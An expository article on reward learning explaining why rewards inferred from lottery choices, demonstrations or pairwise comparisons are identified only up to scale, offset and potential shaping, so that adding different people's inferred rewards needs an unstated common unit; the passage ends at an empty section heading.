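# Why Inferred Rewards Cannot Simply Be Added: Scale, Offset and Potential Shaping in Reward Learning

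## Inferred rewards and what it takes to add them

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person or an artificial agent wants from evidence such as behaviour or comparisons. It produces a function that assigns numbers to outcomes. Engineers use it when they cannot write down the goal of a task by hand. With one person, the function can be used to pick the course of action that suits that person best. Choosing for several people by learning a function for each, adding the functions, and picking the option with the largest total requires a common unit, which evidence about each person separately does not supply.

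### States, rewards and returns

The standard model divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some *state*, such as a cleaning robot's position and the list of rooms that are still dirty. The agent then takes an *action*, such as driving into the next room, and the action and chance together determine the next state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

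A *reward function* gives a number to each step, depending on the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *return* is the discounted total over a whole course of events,

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where R₀ is the reward of the opening step, R₁ that of the step after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at R₂ adds 8.1 to the return. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

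*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy. IRL requires a model of how the agent turns rewards into actions, for example that it always or usually takes the best action. A *reward model* is a function fitted to people's judgments instead. For language models, annotators typically read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training adjusts the function until its scores predict their choices.

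Neither kind of evidence singles out one reward function. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish them, and the same holds for comparisons. A kind of data *identifies* a reward function *up to* certain changes if an unlimited amount of it would determine the function except for those changes. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much ambiguity several kinds of data leave. They proposed that this ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in that use. The ambiguity left by most kinds of data is harmless for finding one agent's optimal policy in a fixed environment.

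### Why lotteries leave scale and offset open

In decision theory, a *utility function* gives each option a number that represents how a person ranks it. When the options are whole courses of events, the return serves as the utility function. A ranking alone barely constrains the numbers. If Ann prefers A to B and B to C, any three numbers in descending order represent her preferences. Choices among lotteries, which are gambles with known odds, constrain the numbers much more.

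Suppose we arbitrarily set Ann's utility for A to 1 and her utility for C to 0. She then chooses between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. When p is close to 0 she takes B, and when p is close to 1 she takes the lottery. Somewhere in between she is indifferent, say at p = 0.6. If she values lotteries by their expected utility, then her utility for B must be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If we had instead set A to 30 and C to 10, the same indifference would have put B at 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22. The new utilities are the old ones times 20, plus 10.

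This holds in general. Let u and v be two utility functions that both represent Ann's choices among lotteries, and let p be the probability at which she is indifferent between some option x and the lottery over A and C. Then

u(x) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C) and v(x) = p·v(A) + (1 − p)·v(C).

Eliminating p gives v(x) = a·u(x) + b, where a and b are the same for every x, and a is positive because both functions put A above C. Conversely, a *positive affine transformation*, which multiplies a utility by a positive number and adds a constant, does the same to the expected utility of every lottery, so no choice changes. Other changes alter some choices. For example, squaring Ann's numbers keeps her ranking but puts B at 0.36, so she would take the lottery at p = 0.6, where she is actually indifferent.

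In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when a person's choices between lotteries can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries, have no cycles in their preferences, treat no outcome as infinitely better or worse than another, and ignore any part that two lotteries share when choosing between them. Anyone who meets these conditions has a utility function that is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

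Temperature scales have the same freedom. A Fahrenheit reading is 1.8 times the Celsius reading plus 32, and neither scale is the true one. On both, the rise from 10 °C to 30 °C is twice the rise from 30 °C to 40 °C. But the ratio of two readings depends on the scale. The reading at 30 °C is three times the reading at 10 °C in Celsius, but in Fahrenheit the two readings are 86 and 50.

Ratios of differences therefore carry real information about a single person. The economist John Harsanyi (2008) explained in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that comparing two utility differences amounts to comparing two even-odds lotteries. Ann's step from C up to B is worth 0.6 and her step from B up to A is worth 0.4, so she would rather have B for certain than toss a coin for A or C. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls both objected that such utilities express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral weight.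 Harsanyi disagreed, but if the objection is right, adding these numbers would be questionable even if everyone's came in the same unit.

The result also holds for rewards that arrive step by step. Skalse and colleagues proved that preferences among lotteries over whole sequences of events determine the return up to a positive affine transformation. The underlying reward function can still vary in its scale, in the rewards for steps that can never occur, and by a family of changes called potential shaping, limited here to those that shift every return by the same constant.

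### Adding Ann's numbers to Bob's

Ann has to share the outcome with Bob, who ranks the options in the opposite order. Bob's utilities are 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C, so he is indifferent between B and a fair coin toss between A and C. Ann's are 1, 0.6 and 0. The sums are 1 for A, 1.1 for B and 1 for C, so the compromise, B, wins.

Both sets of numbers run from 0 to 1 only by convention. Bob's choices would fit 0, 1.5 and 3 just as well, and Ann's would fit 3, 1.8 and 0.

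| Change to the numbers | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | B |
| Bob's tripled | 1 | 2.1 | 3 | C |
| Ann's tripled | 3 | 2.3 | 1 | A |
| Both tripled | 3 | 3.3 | 3 | B |
| 10 added to Bob's | 11 | 11.1 | 11 | B |

Ann and Bob each make the same choices in every row, down to the odds at which they would accept a gamble, yet each option wins in at least one row. If Ann's numbers stay fixed and Bob's are multiplied by k, which can be any positive number given the evidence, the sums for A, B and C are 1, 0.6 + 0.5k and k. B wins when k is between 0.8 and 1.2, A wins below that range and C wins above it.

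Two pairs of utilities fit the same data but recommend different options, so the ambiguity is no longer harmless by the test of Skalse and colleagues, applied here to a pair of utilities instead of one. More lotteries would not help, because each choice compares differences in utility for the same person, never one of Ann's with one of Bob's. Even two people who make identical choices may differ in what is at stake for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two people with the same preferences over three holidays, one for whom the options range from torment to bliss and another for whom all three are more or less bad.

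To convert between two thermometers with unknown scales, it is enough to read both in the same melting ice and then in the same boiling water. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa remarked in 1957 that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people's utilities could both measure. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) takes that remark as the starting point for a theory of common units. According to the paper, later work in economics mostly assumed comparable units and left open when that assumption is justified.

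### Comparing gains and comparing levels

Unlike the other rows, the last row of the table adds 10 to all of Bob's numbers. This raises every sum by 10, so B is still ahead by 0.1. Which option has the highest sum can depend on the unit of each person's utility, but not on its zero point.

List (2002) formally defines the two kinds of comparison in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* A comparison of *units* gives the ratio of one person's gain or loss to another's, while a comparison of *levels* states that one person in one situation is at least as well off as another person in some situation. Harsanyi's everyday example of a unit comparison is deciding which friend would get the most out of a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, which doesn't require knowing which friend is happier overall.

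A line of algebra shows why a sum needs only the units. Let person i's utility be Wᵢ, and rewrite it as aᵢWᵢ + bᵢ, with aᵢ positive. When the group moves from option y to option x, the rewritten sum changes by

Σᵢ aᵢ·[Wᵢ(x) − Wᵢ(y)].

The constants bᵢ have cancelled. If all the aᵢ are equal, the change keeps its sign and the ranking of options stays the same. If the aᵢ can differ from person to person, they act as weights, and when people disagree, different weights can produce almost any ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls the first case *unit comparability*, where the multiplier must be the same for everyone but the constants are free. It calls the second *non-comparability*, where each person's utility can be rescaled and shifted independently without losing information. Lottery choices alone leave Ann's and Bob's utilities non-comparable, which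 is also a starting assumption of several impossibility theorems about collective choice.

Other ways of deciding for a group do need levels. Rawls's *maximin* principle, in its utility version, favours the option whose worst-off person fares best. On the original numbers, the worse-off person gets 0 under A, 0.5 under B and 0 under C, so maximin picks B. Adding 10 to all of Bob's numbers doesn't change how the options rank by sum, but it makes Ann the worse-off person under every option, with 1, 0.6 and 0, so maximin now picks A.

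For utilities that come from lotteries, maximin requires strictly more comparability between people than the sum does. Harsanyi pointed out that anyone who can match levels between two people can also match their gains, because two pairs of equal levels define one equal gain, just as the ice and the boiling water do for the thermometers. But being able to match gains is not enough to match levels. Zero points don't affect how the sum ranks options as long as the same people exist under every option. With a fixed group, the sum and the average utility also rank options identically. If the options differ in how many people there are, adding a constant to each person's utility changes the sum by a different amount in each option, so zero points matter again.

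People have disputed for about a century whether "Bob gains more than Ann" means anything. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that nobody can look into another mind and measure what goes on there, so two people's satisfactions cannot be compared. Harsanyi thought this difficulty was much exaggerated for the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life. He wrote that guesses about other people can go wrong, especially across cultures, but that a judgment can be meaningful even if it is easily mistaken. List distinguishes the claim that the evidence does not settle such comparisons from the claim that they are impossible. The lottery argument supports only the first claim. Regardless of who is right, anyone who adds two utilities has used some ratio of units, even if unintentionally.

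### Where the sum comes up

The clearest case of adding inferred rewards is a machine that serves several people. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied a robot that acts for a number of people whose payoffs it does not initially know. The people first demonstrate their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. The paper's main concern is that people may choose misleadingly to steer the robot. A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, found that this is less of a problem when people earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions, because their work then reveals their preferences. However, even sincere choices do not reveal the unit in which each person's utility is measured.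 If Bob simply acts on his own payoff, he makes the same choices with utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 as with utilities of 0, 1.5 and 3.

Giving each person an explicit weight does not remove the need to choose units for their utilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers a machine that acts for two people, its principals, by maximising w¹U¹ + w²U², where the weights express how far the machine prioritises each of them. Tripling Bob's weight has exactly the same effect as tripling his utilities, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until the units are settled. The paper also shows that fixed weights can fail when the principals hold different beliefs about the world. A fixed weighted sum is then in general not Pareto-optimal, which means that some other policy could be better for one of them, in that person's own judgement, and worse for neither.

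A planner who seeks the best joint outcome for several agents faces the same problem. In economics, the planner may be a government weighing one household's gain from a tax reform against another's loss. In reward learning, it may be an observer who watches several drivers or robots, infers a reward function for each, and searches for the joint plan with the highest total return. Unless something fixes how the inferred scales relate to one another, that plan depends on the arbitrary scale the inference procedure gave each agent's reward.

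When a reward model is trained on many annotators, the sum is harder to see, because nobody infers separate functions and adds them. Instead, training fits one score to everyone's pooled comparisons. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the usual assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that their disagreements are noisy readings of a shared truth. They argue that when people in fact want different things, fitting the score aggregates their preferences and fixes trade-offs between them by a rule nobody has stated. Annotators like Ann and Bob only mark the better of two answers, and they are never asked how much either of them stands to gain.

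## What demonstrations reveal about one agent's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from demonstrations, which are records of what an agent did in each state. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In a task that never ends, these always include every constant reward, including zero, because a constant reward gives every policy the same return and so makes any behaviour optimal.

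Less trivial members of the set are also easy to find. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let V(s) be the return the agent can expect from state s if it keeps acting as observed. Fischer (2012) gives the condition for optimality in matrix form, which requires the observed action in each state to lead to next states whose average V is at least as high as any other action would give. V is proportional to the rewards, so if one reward function meets the condition, seven times that function does too. The sum of any two solutions is also a solution.

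An algorithm has to return a single reward function, so its designers add a rule for choosing one. Ng and Russell chose the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from other policies, according to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) lists later rules based on margins, entropy and Bayesian priors, and notes that none of them guarantees finding the true reward. The rule also sets the reward's scale, since every positive multiple of a solution fits the demonstrations equally well.

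### Potential shaping

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a family of changes to the reward that keeps the same policies optimal in every environment. Choose any function Φ, called a *potential*, that gives a number to each state. *Potential shaping* replaces the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. To see what this does to the return, write out the added terms for a course of events that passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

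G′ = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and the pattern continues. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. With finitely many states Φ is bounded, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero and

G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

Potential shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, because the agent's policy doesn't affect the start state. The same holds from any later state s, where the return of every option shifts by −Φ(s). If a task ends, Φ must be zero in the final state for this to hold.

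For example, a cleaning robot might have three states: Hall, Kitchen and Done. From the hall, it can either stop at once or enter the kitchen, clean it and then stop. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 5 for Hall, 20 for Kitchen and 0 for Done.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to Done (stop at once) | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −3 |
| Hall to Kitchen (enter) | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 12 |
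| Kitchen to Done (clean) | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −10 |

Under the original reward, stopping at once has a return of 2, and walking into the kitchen and cleaning it has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Under the shaped reward, the two returns are −3 and 12 − 0.9 × 10 = 3. Shaping lowers both returns by 5, the potential of the hall, so cleaning is still ahead by 6. But the individual rewards change sign, with walking into the kitchen going from −1 to 12 and cleaning going from 10 to −10.

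In a task without an end, a constant shift of the reward is a special case of shaping, because a potential with the same value k in every state adds −(1 − γ)k to the reward at each step. Shaping with any potential leaves demonstrations unchanged, but it leaves preferences over lotteries unchanged only if the potential is equal across all possible start states.

### A demonstrator who always acts optimally

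How much else demonstrations leave open depends on the assumed link between rewards and actions. The simplest assumption is that the agent always acts optimally. Skalse and colleagues proved that an optimal policy then determines the reward up to what they call *optimality-preserving transformations*. To build one, choose any function Ψ to serve as the new best achievable return from each state. Then set the new rewards R₂ so that, for every state s and action a,

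expected value of R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before.

If Ψ for the robot is 100 for Hall, 1 for Kitchen and 0 for Done, the reward for cleaning must be 1 and the reward for entering the kitchen must be 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 99.1. The reward for stopping at once can be anything below 100, such as 99 or minus a million. Cleaning remains the best plan in either case, but its advantage over stopping changes from 6 to 1 or to about a million.

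This freedom is much wider than that of positive affine transformations, which preserve ratios of differences. Suppose the robot could also mop the hall before stopping, for a total return of 7. The three plans would be worth 8, 7 and 2, so mopping would be a close second. An optimality-preserving transformation could make mopping worth far less than stopping immediately. An observer who sees only optimal behaviour can therefore learn which plan is best, but not how the others compare.

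The theorem assumes that when several actions are equally good, the agent sometimes takes each of them. This assumption rules out the constant reward unless the agent takes every available action. Without it, an observer can't tell whether an action the agent never takes is worse than the chosen one or just as good.

### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

Real agents rarely act optimally all the time, and their mistakes give information about their rewards. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where the inverse temperature β sets how strongly it favors actions with higher Q. If β = 0.5 and Q is 6 higher for the kitchen than for the alternative, the odds are e³ to 1, so the robot enters the kitchen about 95% of the time. An observer who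 knows β can calculate the difference of 6 from that frequency.

In the related *maximum causal entropy* model, the agent maximises its expected return plus a bonus for random choices. The bonus is a weight α times the entropy of the agent's choice in each state, and entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. Here 1/α plays the role of β. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) illustrate the model with a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. A traveller who might make a mistake has reason to prefer the direct train, and the entropy bonus roughly captures this.

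For both models, if β or α is known, Skalse and colleagues proved that the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and *S′-redistribution*. S′-redistribution is any change to the reward that keeps the expected reward of each action in each state the same. It matters only when the reward for a step can depend on the state the step leads to. Suppose the kitchen door is open 80% of the time, and the robot gets a reward of −1 for trying to enter, whether it gets in or not. A reward of 1 for getting in and −9 for finding the door shut has the same average, 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the robot behaves the same way. Rewards for steps that cannot occur can take any value.

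Cao and colleagues derived an explicit formula for the rewards that fit a maximum-causal-entropy agent. They write λ for the entropy weight, π(a|s) for the probability of taking action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) for the probability of then arriving in s′. A reward that depends on state and action fits the policy exactly when it has the form

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

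where the sum runs over the next states s′ and v is any function of the state. Each choice of v gives a different reward, and two such rewards differ by potential shaping. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent ones, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. The missing 100 are the values of v, one for each state. They represent the agent's total prospects from each state, which behaviour does not separate from its immediate rewards.

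Positive scaling is not on the list of changes that leave a noisy agent's behaviour the same, because β is held fixed there. The assumed value of β, rather than the demonstrations, sets the scale of the inferred reward. Doubling all the robot's original rewards, to 4, −2 and 20, increases the kitchen's lead from 6 to 12, but if β is also halved from 0.5 to 0.25, the robot still enters the kitchen about 95% of the time. In the formula of Cao and colleagues, doubling λ and v doubles every reward and leaves every probability unchanged. An observer who does not know β in advance therefore cannot determine the reward's scale either.

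### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

Under Skalse and colleagues' test, every reward that fits the data must lead to the same result. Formally, let f(R) be the data that reward R would produce and g(R) the result we want to compute from R. The data source is sufficient for computing g if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

An inferred reward can be used to find an optimal policy or to rank all policies from best to worst. The ranking matters in practice because learning algorithms often stop at a policy that is good but not optimal. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. The table applies the test to each type of demonstrator, assuming the reward is used in the environment where the observer learned it.

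| Demonstrator | Reward identified up to | Enough for an optimal policy? | Enough to rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, and sometimes takes each best action | Optimality-preserving transformations | Yes | No, except in trivial cases |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy, β or α known | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| The same, β or α unknown | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling | Yes | Yes |

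The changes in the last row are exactly those that preserve the ranking of policies, so we can learn only that ranking from the behaviour of a noisy agent whose β is unknown. Shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, and scaling multiplies every expected return by the same factor. The agent's expected returns are therefore known up to a positive affine transformation, just as Ann's utilities were when we inferred them from lotteries.

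The table applies when the policy is known in every state, but demonstrations cover only the states the agent visited. A noisy agent tries every action, so it eventually visits every state it can reach, whereas an optimal agent may never enter large parts of its environment. The rewards in those parts can take almost any value, as long as they don't make a detour attractive.

All three answers change if the environment changes. Suppose the kitchen door now opens only half the time. Under the reward of −1 in both cases, trying to enter still gives −1. Under the reward of 1 and −9, it now gives −4 on average. Other pairs of rewards that averaged −1 before the change can have any average after it. Skalse and Abate proved that if the transition probabilities change even slightly, the behaviour of any of these demonstrators is not enough to guarantee an optimal policy in the new environment. The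 same holds if the discount factor changes, provided that the agent's actions affect where it ends up.

### Watching the agent in more than one environment

Equivalent rewards can also be told apart by observing behaviour in a new environment where they lead to different choices. The robot's original and shaped rewards led to identical behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose a second robot has the same reward function and the same β of 0.5 but a discount factor of 0.5. If the original reward is the true one, cleaning the kitchen is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4 to this robot and stopping is worth 2, so it enters the kitchen about 73% of the time. If the shaped reward is the true one, cleaning is worth 12 − 0.5 × 10 = 7 and stopping is worth −3, so it enters more than 99% of the time. A modest number of observations would be enough to determine which reward is right.

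Cao and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Each agent's policy gives a version of their formula with its own unknown function v. Both versions describe the same reward, so subtracting one from the other leaves a system of linear equations for the two unknown functions, with one equation for each pair of state and action. If the environments differ enough, the solution is unique up to an added constant, and so is the reward. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of environments *value-distinguishing*. Varying the environment further cannot remove the constant, because adding a constant to the reward never affects behaviour in an endless task.

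The definition of value-distinguishing is hard to check directly, so Rolland and colleagues replaced it with an equivalent test. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ hold that action's transition probabilities in the two environments and I is the identity matrix. They then stack the blocks for all actions vertically, which gives a matrix with 2n columns for n states. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, its number of independent columns, is 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was the required 35 every time. They also recovered the reward up to a constant in a grid of 100 squares, using two agents whose probabilities of moving off course were governed by a parameter set to 0.2 for one and 0.4 for the other.

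Sometimes changing only the discount factor is enough, as in the robot example. This worked in the same grid, and it requires actions that lead to sufficiently different places. A deadline can have a similar effect for a single agent, since the agent behaves differently with one step left than with ten. Cao and colleagues proved that a time-limited task can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time, the observer knows the final payoff, and the agent's possible routes through the states vary enough.

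Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of observed agents identifies the reward if some variable, such as the weather, evolves independently of the agent's actions, which is common in real environments. An agent may enjoy sunshine, but that enjoyment never influences what it does if none of its actions affects the weather. In their version of the grid with wind, the reward remained unidentified, but behaviour under four different wind distributions was enough to train an optimal agent for other wind distributions. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. When they assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, they could recover it exactly, including its additive constant.

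These results require strong assumptions. The reward must depend only on the state and the action, because otherwise S′-redistribution makes it ambiguous again. The observer must also know the transition probabilities, the discount factors and the noise level λ. A tiny error in the estimated probabilities can change the rank of a matrix, so Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version of the test with a margin for such errors.

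None of this puts Ann's reward on the same scale as Bob's. If Ann's λ, her reward and her unknown functions v are all multiplied by the same positive number, her behaviour stays the same in every environment and under every discount factor. Extra environments allow Ann's rewards to be compared across situations, but only in units of her own λ, while Bob's rewards are in units of his. As Cao and colleagues note, earlier work by Amin and Singh, which did not assume a known noise level, identified rewards from several environments only up to scale and shift. The theorems allow the observed agents to be different individuals, but only by assuming that they share one reward function, and therefore a common scale. They don't cover two people with different aims.

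### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

People are neither exactly optimal nor exactly Boltzmann-rational, so any model that assumes they are will be somewhat wrong. The effect on the inferred reward varies greatly with the kind of error. Skalse and Abate proved that if an observer assumes the wrong β for an otherwise Boltzmann-rational agent, the inferred reward has the wrong scale but still ranks all policies correctly. This is the only kind of error for which that guarantee holds, and the same is true of α in the entropy model. The error is harmless when the observer serves only that agent, but it matters when rewards are added, because the sum depends on their scale.

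More elaborate noise models are unlikely to avoid the link between scale and noise. Suppose an agent's choice probabilities depend continuously on its reward but not on the reward's scale. Shrinking the reward towards zero then never changes the agent's behaviour, so by continuity the agent must behave as it would with a reward of zero. Since this holds for every reward function, all of them would produce the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate use this result to argue that models with continuous noise should generally be sensitive to scale, as the two standard models are.

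Errors in the discount factor can do much more damage. Suppose the robot's true rewards are the original 2, −1 and 10, but it discounts at 0.89 while the observer assumes 0.9. Cleaning the kitchen is then worth −1 + 0.89 × 10 = 7.9 to the robot. A reward of −901.1 for entering and 1010 for cleaning also gives 7.9 at the assumed discount factor, so it fits the observed behaviour. At the true discount factor, though, it makes cleaning worth −2.2, so the robot should stop at once for a reward of 2. An error of 0.01 has reversed the recommendation because large potentials magnify it. Skalse and Abate proved that such failures can occur with any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small.

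Their theorems concern the worst case. A method that favours small rewards is unlikely to choose −901.1 and 1010, so typical errors may be much smaller. But they would then be smaller because of the preference for small rewards, which is one more rule for choosing among solutions. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them.

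Learning the model of the demonstrator from the same behaviour does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that inferring the reward and the agent's way of choosing together, with a preference for simpler pairs of the two, always leaves some badly wrong pairs among the solutions. For example, an agent that minimises its reward can behave the same way as one that maximises the negative of that reward.

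### People who discount in other ways

All the results so far assume that the agent discounts exponentially, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. Behavioural research suggests that *hyperbolic* discounting describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), with k > 0. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends the analysis to agents that discount hyperbolically.

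Their example is a person who considers joining a gym. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home has a reward of 0. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t, so the whole plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, and the person prefers it to going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and the person prefers to go home. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals in general.

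An observer must therefore also decide how the person handles the change of mind. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises, a *naïve* one buys the membership but then goes home, and a *sophisticated* one foresees this and never buys it. For noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated types, Skalse and Abate proved that behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping, which again shifts the value of all actions in a state by the same amount. The exact ambiguity for resolute agents is not yet known.

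This ambiguity can matter even when the observer has the right model and serves only one person. Suppose a machine learns the reward from a hyperbolic discounter and then plans for that person with exponential discounting, perhaps to protect them from their own reversals. Skalse and Abate showed that, for tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps and in which actions can affect the next state, every true reward has an alternative that fits the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under the new discounting. The only possible exception is a discount factor equal to the ratio of the person's first two weights, which is 0.5 for the gym-goer. Even with that factor, the problem arises in some environments, because the gym-goer's third weight is 1/3 and exponential discounting would make it 1/4.

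## What pairwise comparisons reveal, and how choice noise sets the unit

Reward models usually learn from people's pairwise comparisons through the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rate sports teams from the results of their matches. For a prompt x and two answers y and z, it sets the probability that a person picks y to

P(y over z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

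The logistic function σ turns a reward gap into a choice probability p. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Conversely, the gap equals the log odds of the choice, log(p/(1 − p)), measured in *logits*.

Training adjusts r to make the average of the loss

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

as small as possible, where y⁺ is the answer the annotator picked and y⁻ is the other one. If the reward model puts the picked answer ahead by 2, the loss for that pair is 0.13, and if it puts it behind by 2, the loss is 2.13. When annotators judge the same pair many times, the average loss is lowest where the predicted probability matches the actual share of choices. The learned gap then equals the log odds of those choices, so it measures how lopsided they are.

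*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes two possible sources of the randomness. In its main derivation, each annotator is perfectly consistent but has a personal bias for or against each answer. If the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, an annotator drawn at random picks y with exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. The same formula follows if the randomness is instead in each person's judgment, which varies from one occasion to the next. Only this second version describes an individual's reward, because the first combines the preferences of many people.

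### Offsets that comparisons cannot reveal

Adding 100 to every reward changes no gap and therefore no prediction. With language models the freedom is larger. Both answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt, so a separate constant C(x) for each prompt cancels as well:

[r(x, y) + C(x)] − [r(x, z) + C(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, z).

Suppose a reward model gives two recipes scores of 3 and 2, and two answers to a tax question scores of −1 and −5. Adding 50 to both tax scores, making them 49 and 45, would fit the comparisons within each prompt equally well. So we can't tell from these comparisons whether the better recipe is a better answer than the better tax advice. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the best answer to each prompt.

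The offsets depend on which items people compare. The comparisons form a graph in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items that someone has compared. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the standard result that if the lines connect all the points, directly or through other items, and some set of scores reproduces the choice probabilities, then those scores are unique up to one added constant. If the points fall into separate groups with no lines between them, each group has its own constant. For example, if the teams in two football leagues never meet, results within each league can't show which league is stronger. Answers to different prompts also form separate groups, so each prompt has its own constant.

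Log odds add up along a chain of comparisons. If i beats k with log odds of 2 and k beats j with log odds of 1, the model predicts that i beats j with log odds of 3. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that such inferences become fragile when some choices are nearly certain. Near certainty, a small error in a probability produces a large error in the reward gap. In the paper's example, people pick i over k 99% of the time and k over j 2% of the time, which implies that they would pick i over j about 67% of the time. If the model learns 98.01% instead of 99%, the prediction drops to 50%. If it learns 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5% by the paper's formula, although the paper prints 96%.

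The data used to train reward models for language models rarely contains long chains of comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast it with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of competing language models. Its data covers 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in a single comparison, so N answers have only N/2 comparisons, too few to connect them all. The reward model can still score every answer because it computes scores from features of the text, giving similar answers similar scores. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can recover the true preference probabilities this way if the true reward varies smoothly enough with the features. They also argue for asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts, which would connect the separate groups of answers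 and leave only one unknown constant, shared by all the rewards.

Limited comparison data leaves much more than an additive constant undetermined. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size on the same comparisons, changing only the random seeds. Among models of the same size, accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries and of chatbot answers had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new outputs, they disagreed more than half the time.

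### Combining several reward models

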